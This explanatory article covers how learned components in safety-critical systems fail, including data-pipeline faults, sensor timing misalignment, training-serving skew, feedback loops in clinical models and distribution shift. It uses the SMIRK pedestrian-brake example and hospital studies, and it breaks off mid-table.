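# How AI components fail in safety-critical systems: faulty data, brittle neural networks and unchecked inputs

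## What does it mean for an AI component to fail?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill, such as a car's brakes, an airliner's flight controls or a hospital's infusion pump. Many such systems now contain an AI component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the software that supplies its input and reads its output. Cars use AI components to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to read scans. Some of their failures would be familiar to any engineer, such as those caused by a bad sensor reading. Others arise because the component's behaviour is learned from data. A model can answer wrongly on an input unlike anything in its training data, and if nothing checks the input first, the rest of the system acts on the answer as if it were correct.

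### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

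A component's failure is in turn a fault for the system around it. For example, a programmer might leave a wrong brightness setting for night images in the camera software of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. This fault has no effect by day. After dark, the software produces a nearly black frame, which is an error, and the image-recognition model misses a pedestrian, so the component has failed. The missed pedestrian is a new fault for the braking system. Its record of the road ahead is wrong, and the car does not brake.

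A hazard is a state of the whole system. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as one that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. A car that is not braking for a person in its path is in a hazardous state even if the person jumps clear.

### A pedestrian brake, stage by stage

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the code, training data and safety argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A simplified, camera-only version has five stages.

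A forward-facing camera takes 10 frames a second. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, the car travels almost two metres between frames. Preprocessing code converts each frame to the size and number range the neural network takes. The network returns boxes around suspected pedestrians, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score too low. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's cut-off at 0.448 to hold false boxes to about one per thousand images. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates the distance *d* to the person and the speed *v* at which the gap is closing. The car brakes if the time to collision, *d*/*v*, falls below four seconds, which at 70 km/h is about 78 metres from a person standing still.

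SMIRK uses radar for tracking, and its network receives an image only after the radar detects an object less than four seconds away. Without the radar, every step after the camera depends on the network's bounding boxes.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for the system, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Ghost braking is an emergency stop for something that is not a person, and it can also kill. They judged that a driver has a good chance of making up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

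### A network's specification is its training data

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, using the parameters as weights, then applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results on. SMIRK's network, an off-the-shelf design called YOLOv5s, has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. It takes in a frame of 360,960 pixels and outputs boxes, with no line of code that describes a leg or a face.

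The parameters get their values in training. A computer runs the network on images for which the correct boxes are already known, eight images at a time in SMIRK's case. It measures how far the predicted boxes are from the correct ones, works out which small change to each parameter would shrink that gap, and makes those changes. Borg and colleagues went through the training images ten times and then fixed the parameters. In operation, the network performs the same calculation with the fixed parameters, but there are no correct boxes to compare its predictions with.

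Ordinary software starts from a written specification. If the specification requires a valve to open above a certain pressure, a programmer can write the rule and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody can write a similar specification for "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, note that engineers often turn to machine learning because they lack a specification, and that they might not need it if they had one. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training images should get an answer between their two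 labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

SMIRK shows how wide the gap can be. Its requirements call for the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but its training images contain only three simulated figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. A child and a construction worker appear only in the images for the final test. Borg and colleagues separated the figures because the setting is so narrow that the training and test images would otherwise be too similar for a fair test. Even so, the network's only training examples of pedestrians were three adults on a simulated country road.

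SMIRK is also designed for a narrow setting. Its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, is a rural road in clear daylight with at most one upright pedestrian and no other traffic. People sitting or lying on the road fall outside this domain.

### Three classes of failure

Safety engineers have long sorted failures into two classes, random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because some part has degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the design, software or requirements, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design or the way people make or operate the product. Engineers can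 predict the rate of random hardware failures across many units with reasonable accuracy, but they have no comparable way to predict systematic failures. A spare camera can take over from a broken one, but running a second copy of a faulty program doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake at the same moment.

A neural network can miss a person in heavy rain even when every chip works and the code does exactly what its programmers intended. The car industry's standard for such cases, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), attributes them to functional insufficiency, meaning that the system has no faults in the traditional sense but can't do what the situation requires. The shortfall may be in the system's performance or in its specification. The causes ISO lists include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations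 in sensor input, and the standard singles out machine learning as an area where these causes matter.

All three classes can enter the pedestrian brake, and at several points.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A row of the sensor dies and leaves a black stripe in every frame | Random hardware failure |
| Camera | Low sun washes out the part of the frame where the person is | Functional insufficiency |
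| Preprocessing | The code swaps the red and blue colour values | Systematic failure |
| Network | A worn memory cell alters a parameter | Random hardware failure |
| Network | The network returns no box for a person in an unusual pose | Functional insufficiency |
| Tracker | The code assumes 5 frames a second, halves every speed and brakes late | Systematic failure |
| Brake decision | The four-second limit leaves too little room on ice | Functional insufficiency |

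The boundary between the last two classes is debatable. In the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, Bell, who once chaired the IEC working group on functional safety, defines systematic faults to include any specification or design fault that makes a system fail on a particular combination of inputs or in a particular environment. That would include a network that fails to detect people in the rain. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. A separate class is useful in practice because the older car standard, ISO 26262, is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. A network with a gap in its training data may not depart from any written specification, so a search for departures can find nothing even though the car fails to brake.

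### When a correct answer is dangerous

Knowing the cause of a failure is not enough to determine whether the output endangers anyone. Smith and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore sorted the outputs of learned components by how they contribute to hazards. An output is expected if the component is performing as it did in validation, on the kinds of input covered by the requirements. It is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value, such as the correct label. Hazardous outputs fall into four "hazard contribution modes": expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

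An expected and accurate hazard can occur in a lane-keeping function. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image and estimates the car's distance to them. On one stretch, road workers have removed the old markings, but traces remain, and the training data included no such traces. The network locates the old lines correctly and measures the distance to them accurately. The steering system then uses these measurements as designed, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane.

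Whether the network was wrong depends on how its task is defined. It was wrong if the task was to find the markings in force, but the developers measured accuracy against their labels, and the label here was "lane marking". Smith and colleagues define accuracy by such a reference value and do not require the reference to match what the whole system needs. By that definition, the network would count as accurate on the same stretch of road where it steers the car out of its lane.

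They also separate three limits on an output's error: the bound within which it counts as accurate, the larger error that the requirement tolerates, and the safety threshold, beyond which the system becomes hazardous. Suppose a distance estimate counts as accurate within 5 cm and meets the requirement within 15 cm, but in a narrow lane the car crosses the line if the network overestimates the distance by more than 3 cm. An overestimate of 4 cm is then accurate but unsafe. An overestimate of 10 cm is inaccurate and unsafe, yet still meets the requirement. An underestimate of 10 cm is just as inaccurate but does no harm, at least on that side of the lane. The safety threshold has to come from an analysis of the car and the road, and testing the network alone cannot establish it.

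Sensor errors that no one allowed for can make lane lines seem farther away than they are, which is expected performance with error. An unmanned aircraft may have learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which works in many situations. But when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so a left turn takes it into the other's path. This performance is unexpected but accurate. A network with good average scores may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, which is unexpected performance with error. Smith and colleagues suppose that better data and testing can prevent many hazards from expected performance, while handling those from unexpected performance will depend more on detection and recovery during operation. They offer the modes as a guide for thinking and do not claim the list is complete. The modes also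 do not replace failure mode and effects analysis, the established method of listing how each part can fail, because a failure mode may be harmless and a hazard contribution mode may involve no failure.

SMIRK provides an example of the converse, a wrong box that would do no damage. Borg and colleagues score each box by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A prediction that scores below 0.5 counts as a false positive. One of their examples scores 0.3 because the predicted box is much smaller than the true one; a single stray pixel of the pedestrian had probably stretched the true box. The predicted box still contains a person, so braking would be the right action if that person were on a collision course.

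A system can therefore be unsafe even when its components are accurate, or safe even when they are not. IEEE, the engineering society, similarly distinguishes reliability from safety, because a highly reliable system can still be unsafe if its normal operation exposes people to harm. *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), an ASK Magazine article for NASA's engineers, put managing hazards ahead of eliminating component failures.

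### Why the failures are usually silent

Avižienis and colleagues divide failures into signaled ones, which come with a warning, and unsignaled ones. They reserve the term "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing. In machine learning, the phrase usually means instead that a component keeps producing plausible but wrong output without raising an error.

AI components tend to fail without signalling an error because of how a network computes. The network applies the same multiplications and additions to any camera frame of the right size and produces a well-formed result, whether the frame shows a street or just mud on the lens. This arithmetic has no equivalent of the crash or error code that conventional software often produces when something is badly wrong. The confidence score is not an independent check, because it comes from the same trained calculation as the bounding box.

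Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it will miss some. The National Academies explain that deep networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image needed for the training task. A new kind of object that differs from familiar ones only in other aspects gets nearly the same internal representation, so the detector does not flag it.

In the pedestrian brake, the network's most dangerous output is an empty list of boxes. This is the correct output for an empty road, and the network produces it thousands of times on an uneventful drive. If the list is also empty when a person is standing in the road, the tracker has nothing to track and the car doesn't brake, even though the tracker and the brake decision are both working as designed. Borg and colleagues rated this hazard as highly controllable because the driver can brake, but that holds only if the driver is watching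 the road, since the car gives no warning.

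## How do data pipelines feed a model wrong data?

An AI component in operation gets its input from a data pipeline, the chain of sensors, databases and code that collects data, converts it and delivers it to the model. A separate pipeline, often built by different people, supplied the training data, and training fitted the model's parameters to the numbers that pipeline produced. If the operational pipeline starts to deliver different numbers, the model's answers get worse even though the model has not changed.

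*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways pipelines fail: bad values, renamed or dropped columns, changes at the source, overloaded machines, scheduling failures and problems in the model's training. The list describes general business pipelines and isn't backed by measurements, but hospitals and cars rely on similar chains of software. Faults that leave data flowing are more dangerous than an overloaded machine or a stuck job, which often stops the pipeline and so gets noticed.

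### A feature stuck at -1

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure based on an outage at Google. The model retrained daily on the previous day's requests. One of its features (individual inputs) was a whole number that the software fetched from another system. An engineer reorganising the code introduced a bug that made this fetch fail for some requests. When the fetch failed, the code passed on an error value, -1.

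Downstream code accepted the -1 because the feature only had to be a whole number. The model still returned predictions, but they were less accurate for the affected requests. The system logged those requests with their outcomes and used them as training data the next day. The new model learned from rows in which the feature carried no information, so it did badly on such requests too. This continues until someone finds the bug, and fixing the call does not immediately fix a model trained on days of bad rows.

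A default value could do similar damage in the pedestrian brake. Suppose the tracker uses the car's own speed, from the wheel sensors, to calculate the closing speed *v*. If a speed message goes missing and the code substitutes zero, the calculated closing speed to a person standing in the road is also zero. The time to collision is then *d*/0, which standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates to infinity without stopping the program. Infinity is not below the four-second threshold, so the car doesn't brake.

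Zinkevich and colleagues draw their examples from online services such as advertising and video recommendation, where a bad prediction rarely hurts anyone. The silent substitution can also occur in any component that fetches inputs from elsewhere. Daily retraining is less relevant to a network like SMIRK's, whose parameters stay fixed after training, but a manufacturer that gathers driving data to train its next version would run the same loop more slowly.

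### Missing values, units and codes

Engineers also fill gaps in data on purpose, often with the mean or median of the known values. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several filling methods, and the median did worse than the mean in every experiment. They attribute this to fields that hold only 0 or 1. If enough 1s go missing, the median of the remaining values changes from 1 to 0, and the software fills every gap with 0.

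A change of units is just as hard to spot from inside the program, because the wrong value can still be a positive number of a believable size. Suppose an update switches the pedestrian brake's distance estimate to feet but leaves the speed in metres per second. When a person is 50 metres ahead, the software receives a distance of 164. At 70 km/h the true time to collision is 2.6 seconds, but the software calculates 8.4 seconds and delays braking.

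Fields can also disappear or appear twice. If the code finds columns by name, a missing column usually causes an error. If it finds them by position, every later column moves up one place, and the model may take a patient's blood pressure as the heart rate. Duplicates distort anything the pipeline counts or adds up, such as drug doses. They sometimes cause obvious failures, as when duplicate entries in a file of model features brought down much of the web-traffic company Cloudflare's network in November 2025.

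A change in data format can make a model's inputs wrong. In 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the ICD, the international list of diagnosis codes. The code for type 2 diabetes without complications changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model with a yes/no input for code 250.00 now receives "no" for every new patient with this diagnosis. Because "no" is a valid input, no error appears.

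*AI Gone Astray* (2022) examined how new diagnosis codes affected models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The commercial models were not public, so the researchers trained their own on the published lists of features. Over the years, the AUROC of models with the features used by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, fell by 0.08 to 0.20. The AUROC of models with the more stable features used by another company, Dascena, fell by 0.02 to 0.05. When the researchers retrained the Epic-style models without diagnosis codes, the drop shrank by 0.15, so the new codes account for much of it. The drop might have been smaller at a hospital that retrained its model regularly.

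A new record system can have the same effect on a larger scale. In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose intensive-care records make up the widely used research database MIMIC, switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) pointed out that standard evaluations on MIMIC overestimate performance because the public version scrambles the dates. Researchers can therefore unknowingly train a model on newer records than the ones they test it on.

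*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models on patient records using the actual years of care, from 2002 to 2012. For models that predict death in intensive care, AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 in that period, enough to make a good model no better than chance. When the researchers grouped features that had different names but the same meaning, the largest drop shrank to 0.06. For models that predict length of stay, it shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Grouping doesn't change the patients or their treatment, which suggests that most of the worst drop came from how staff and software recorded them. But someone had to define the groups by hand for this one database, and another hospital would need its own.

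### Stale frames and misaligned timestamps

A data pipeline can deliver correct data too late. If the process that reads a camera hangs, the software may keep sending the last good frame. The image is sharp and real, so the network detects the pedestrian, but at an outdated position. The pedestrian's bounding box also stays the same size in every repeated frame, so a tracker that relies on the boxes calculates a closing speed of zero even if the vehicle is approaching. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) repeated between 10% and 90% of the frames in driving data and found that detection got worse in proportion to the share of stuck frames.

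Systems with several sensors can also combine readings taken at different times. Many self-driving cars use both cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, and the software must match each image to a scan. A common method pairs the two with the closest timestamps and accepts the pair if the difference is below a set tolerance. As Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, this method checks only the timestamps and not the content, so it accepts an old scan with a fresh timestamp.

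Camera and lidar data can be misaligned even when their timestamps are accurate. A spinning lidar typically takes a tenth of a second or less to sweep around the car, so it records different objects in a single scan at slightly different moments. The driving dataset paper *CATS-V2V* (2025) compared three ways of matching camera and lidar data. Matching by timestamps alone gave an average overlap between corresponding boxes of 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An improved way of matching whole frames raised that to 0.45, and timing each object by its own lidar points raised it to 0.46, which still leaves considerable error. In *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026), the best alignment needed a different delay for each of three cameras (30, 50 and 65 milliseconds), so a single correction would have been wrong for at least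 two of them.

Three recent experiments measured what such delays do to detection. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used data from the fleet of Zoox, a company that builds self-driving taxis. It reports recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model found, with the camera always 100 milliseconds late. Shahriar and colleagues delayed the lidar by one frame in two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncBEV*, also delayed the lidar in nuScenes, but first corrected the scan for the car's own movement, as many systems do. The two lidar studies report mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or puts boxes in the wrong place.

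| Experiment | Delay | Measure | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Zoox data | Camera, 100 ms | Pedestrian recall | 37.6% | 5.7% |
| Shahriar and colleagues, KITTI | Lidar, one frame | Pedestrian mAP | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| Shahriar and colleagues, nuScenes | Lidar, one frame | Pedestrian mAP | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, nuScenes | Lidar, 250 ms | Moving-object mAP | 36.8 | 21.1 |

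The Zoox model did far better with no camera than with a late one. When Fan and colleagues switched the camera input off, pedestrian recall was 37.5%, almost the same as with an on-time camera. The model could manage without a sensor because its training had included examples with one missing, but it had included none with late images. The model also received the time difference between the sensors as an input, but this did not help because it had not been trained on large differences. When the researchers added artificially delayed examples to the training data, equal to about 1.25% of the original data, recall with the late camera rose to 34.4% and performance on punctual data barely changed. They recommend that a car use late data up to a limit such as 150 milliseconds and ignore the sensor beyond that.

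Correcting for the car's own movement helps more with parked cars than with pedestrians, because it accounts for how far the car has travelled since the scan but not how far a pedestrian has walked. In Wang and colleagues' test, a quarter-second delay lowered mAP for stationary objects by about one point after the correction, while mAP for moving objects fell by over 40%.

Models differ in which sensor's delay harms them most, so a timing tolerance that is safe for one detector may not protect another. The detector that Shahriar and colleagues ran on KITTI hardly suffered when the camera was late. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) found a similar imbalance in two tracking systems, where a lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut a robustness score from 1.0 to about 0.4 and the same camera delay lowered it by only 10% to 20%. But Zoox's model, which looks for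 objects in the camera's view, broke down when the camera was late.

These studies don't establish how often the delays occur on the road. Fan and colleagues found cameras and lidars running a frame late in a 30-minute log from one of their vehicles, but they had picked a busy scene to strain the system. The makers of the nuScenes dataset discarded badly synchronised scenes, so Wang and colleagues had to create delays by substituting older scans. Shahriar and colleagues studied deliberate attacks. In a simulator, their replayed lidar data made a car fail to detect an oncoming truck and crash into it head-on, and in another run the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a real car.

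### Training-serving skew

Training and operation often use different code to prepare the same kind of data. Researchers may shrink camera images with a library that averages neighbouring pixels, while the software in the car saves time by keeping every second pixel. Both produce an image of the right size, but the car's version has rougher edges than the training images. Training-serving skew is a difference like this one, caused by how people and software produce the data rather than by a change in the world. Zinkevich and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

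Feature skew means that a feature has different values in training and in operation for the same example. This can happen when a developer adds a feature to the training code but forgets to add it to the operational code. A less obvious cause is "time travel". Suppose a model predicts whether people will click on an advertisement, and one feature is the number of clicks so far. In operation, the software looks up the current count in a database. If engineers build the training set from the same database a week later, the count also includes that week's clicks, so the model learns from information it won't have when it makes a prediction.

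Distribution skew means that the values in a whole batch of training data follow a different pattern from those in operation. Companies often train on a sample because they have too much data to use it all, and a flaw in the sampling can leave some cases over- or underrepresented.

Scoring/serving skew arises when a system acts on only some of the examples its model scores. A video site might score a hundred videos and show ten. If the user clicks on one, the next day's training data gains one positive example and nine negative ones. The other ninety videos get no label and are left out, so training has little chance to correct a score that was wrongly low. SMIRK could develop a similar gap. Its radar determines which images reach the network, so retraining on those images alone would leave out people the radar missed.

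Time travel, the use of data before it would have been available, is a particular risk in hospitals because staff often enter measurements late and backdate them. A research database may show an 8 a.m. temperature reading that a nurse entered at 11 a.m., so a model running at 9 a.m. would not have had it.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such differences reduced a real model's performance. The model predicts which patients at University of Michigan Health will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, in hospital. Its training data came from a research database that received records between a day and a week late. For live predictions, the team built a faster pipeline with a delay of under eight hours and ran the model silently for almost a year on 26,864 hospital stays.

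The model's AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's research data and 0.767 live, a gap of 0.011. To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the same live patients' data from the research database. On this version the AUROC was 0.783. The passage of a year had therefore not lowered the AUROC (0.778 - 0.783 = -0.005), and the change of pipeline accounted for the whole loss (0.783 - 0.767 = 0.016). The loss was small and not statistically significant. By contrast, most of the decline in the accuracy of the risk figures themselves came from the passage of time.

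Some individual patients had larger differences than the averages suggest. Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed between the two pipelines at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. In 46 hospital stays, the risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.5. In 41 of those stays, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days. A hospital that monitored only the overall AUROC could easily overlook these patients.

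### Wrong labels and worst-case corruption

Wrong labels harm a model during training. If an annotator overlooks a person in a dark coat, training counts a correct box around that person as a mistake and adjusts the network to leave it out. The program reports no error because the labels are its only source for the right answer. If the test images have the same omissions, the network also gets a good score for failing to detect people in dark coats.

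The harm from data errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program called SAVAGE that looks for the most harmful realistic pattern. A user sets the type of error, such as missing values or wrong labels, and the share of rows it may affect. SAVAGE then picks a group of rows that meet simple conditions, corrupts them, retrains the model and measures the result. It keeps the conditions that did the most damage, adds more and repeats, while a second search adjusts details such as the cut-off values.

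In one test, a model had to identify people with diabetes in a table of 905 patients. On clean data its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95. SAVAGE found that the most harmful gaps were in the data for people with diabetes who had had at most two pregnancies and had no family history of the disease. The score fell to 0.81 when this pattern affected 10% of rows and to 0.36 when it affected 30%. With error patterns hand-written by experts for an earlier benchmark, the scores were 0.88 and 0.87. Random errors also did less damage than SAVAGE's. In a separate comparison, where a tenth of the data was corrupted, the worst of 100 random corruptions left a model with an AUROC of 0.85, while SAVAGE's choice lowered it to 0.58.

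Wrong labels harmed model performance more than missing values did. On census data about income, errors in 15% of labels lowered the AUROC below 0.6 with every automatic cleaning method the researchers used.

SAVAGE does not estimate how likely its worst-case error patterns are. Real errors plausibly do have some pattern, though. In 398 public census tables, Zhu and colleagues could predict from the other columns which values would be missing, with an F1 above 0.9 for 91% of the columns that had gaps. Their experiments used tables about people and mostly corrupted the training data, so the figures do not carry over to camera images, but the warning about random tests probably does. Annotators are more likely to miss people who are in dim light at dusk or behind parked cars, and a test that deletes labels at random would not reproduce that pattern.

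### When a working model spoils its own training data

Retraining a medical model on recent data, the usual advice when its performance slips, can make it worse even if the pipeline works perfectly. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, the doctors act on the warning and the patient survives. The record now combines a dangerous set of symptoms with the label "survived". The label is true, so no check would reject it, but a model trained on enough such records will learn that the symptoms are less dangerous than they are.

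Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process. They split intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and pretended to use it in the next. They changed the outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, then retrained the model. They set each model's alarm level to catch 90% of deaths.

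When only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Out of 100 survivors, 73 would now trigger a false alarm instead of 56. In the published version of the study, which used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, a single retraining lowered specificity by 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. These are relative losses, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

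The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Vaid and colleagues themselves chose the share of lives saved, and they assumed that 1% of the patients the model considered safe, rightly or wrongly, would come to harm through neglect. Specificity swung widely from one period to the next, so the result of any single retraining is unreliable. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the 5% rate.

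A model can also spoil the training data for a different model. The researchers simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because some of the deaths it would have learned from no longer happened. A pedestrian detector is less exposed to this feedback because its labels record where a person was standing, and they stay correct whether or not the car brakes.

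Vaid and colleagues tried to fix the retrained model by either adding a feature that recorded whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, or leaving patients out of the training data if staff had acted. Neither remedy fully restored the specificity, and both depend on a record of which warnings doctors acted on.

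## Why do neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data?

A neural network may answer wrongly even when the data pipeline delivers every value correctly, because its training data included few similar inputs. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on daytime images may miss people at night, even with a clean lens, correct labels and working code. Training reduces the average error on the training data, so rare kinds of input have little influence on what the network learns.

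### Training minimises an average

Training looks for parameters that make the average error over the training examples as small as possible. For *n* examples with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it lowers

(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

where *f* is the network and *L*, the loss, measures how far an answer is from the correct one. Every example usually has the same weight, so a situation that makes up 5% of the examples supplies 5% of the terms. A situation with no examples supplies none. The network still returns an answer there, but that answer is a by-product of fitting other images.

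Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in night images, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If a customer's car encounters 40% of its pedestrians at night, the same network has a miss rate of 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%, more than three times the test figure.

Similar arithmetic helps explain why the night-time rate was so high. If 5% of the training pedestrians also appear at night, halving the night-time misses lowers the average by 0.25 percentage points. Cutting the daytime misses from 1% to 0.74% lowers it by about as much, and may be easier. The National Academies report that statistical learning generally tends to lose accuracy on rare cases in gaining it on common ones. They say this often causes problems when a medical imaging system moves from the university hospital that supplied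 its training data to a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

Developers can avoid a misleading average by reporting a detector's daytime and night-time rates separately, so that anyone can calculate the overall rate for a different mix of day and night. But if they tested the detector only in daylight, they have no night-time rate to use in that calculation.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

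Distribution shift is a change between training and operation in how often each input occurs or in how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. If *X* is the input and *Y* is the correct answer, these two quantities are written *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*|*X*).

- **Covariate shift:** *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. The customer who drives more at night is an example.
- **Label shift:** *P*(*Y*) changes but *P*(*X*|*Y*), the appearance of inputs with a given answer, stays the same. When a school closes for the day, more frames contain a person, but people look as they did before.
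- **Concept shift:** *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. After roadworks, a faint line that used to mark the edge of a lane may no longer do so.

Label shift alone can change how often an alarm is correct. Suppose a medical model catches 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20 patients in 1,000 are ill, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. If 100 in 1,000 are ill, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so nearly half are correct.

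Real events often mix the three. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) cites earlier reports that one hospital shut down its sepsis model during the Covid-19 pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled. The alert rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. Covid-19 raises the risk of sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. It also causes fever and rapid breathing in patients without sepsis, so symptoms that used to suggest sepsis may have had another cause.

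The same study found no such surge in its own models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained the models on earlier records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year for any condition. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the illness occurs, drifted for sepsis and delirium, but according to the researchers' analysis this did not make the models less useful for clinical decisions.

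This is reasonable evidence that a model can keep working through a pandemic, but it has limits. Each model learned from data from the hospital where the researchers later tested it, so the study offers little evidence of how a model would perform at a new one. The discharge codes used as labels also don't record when an illness began, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after the illness began. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus, the company behind the models.

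### Shortcuts

The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If most bear photographs in a collection show snow and most dog photographs don't, a system that uses snow to identify bears does well in training and on test photographs from the same collection, but it mistakes a dog in the snow for a bear.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails when the data differ systematically. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but when position no longer indicated the shape,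 it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in the data favoured using the object's shape over its position or the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons because they were smaller.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also appear to diagnose disease. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

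When the inputs are columns in a table, experts can remove some shortcuts by hand. For the German hospital models, clinicians listed inputs to leave out, such as those that usually appear only after staff suspect the illness. But standard image networks rely heavily on surface texture, which experts can't delete from a photograph without changing the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues show that such networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

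SMIRK's training images contain only three adult figures, so a rule such as "an upright shape of adult height" might fit those images as well as "a person" does. Moving SMIRK from its simulator to a real road would also change its inputs, which the National Academies call sim-to-real shift.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If several rules fit the data equally well, which one a network learns can depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good test scores.

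The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting parameters. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, that all started from the same training on 300 million images and differed in the random choices of the final training stage. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

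| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
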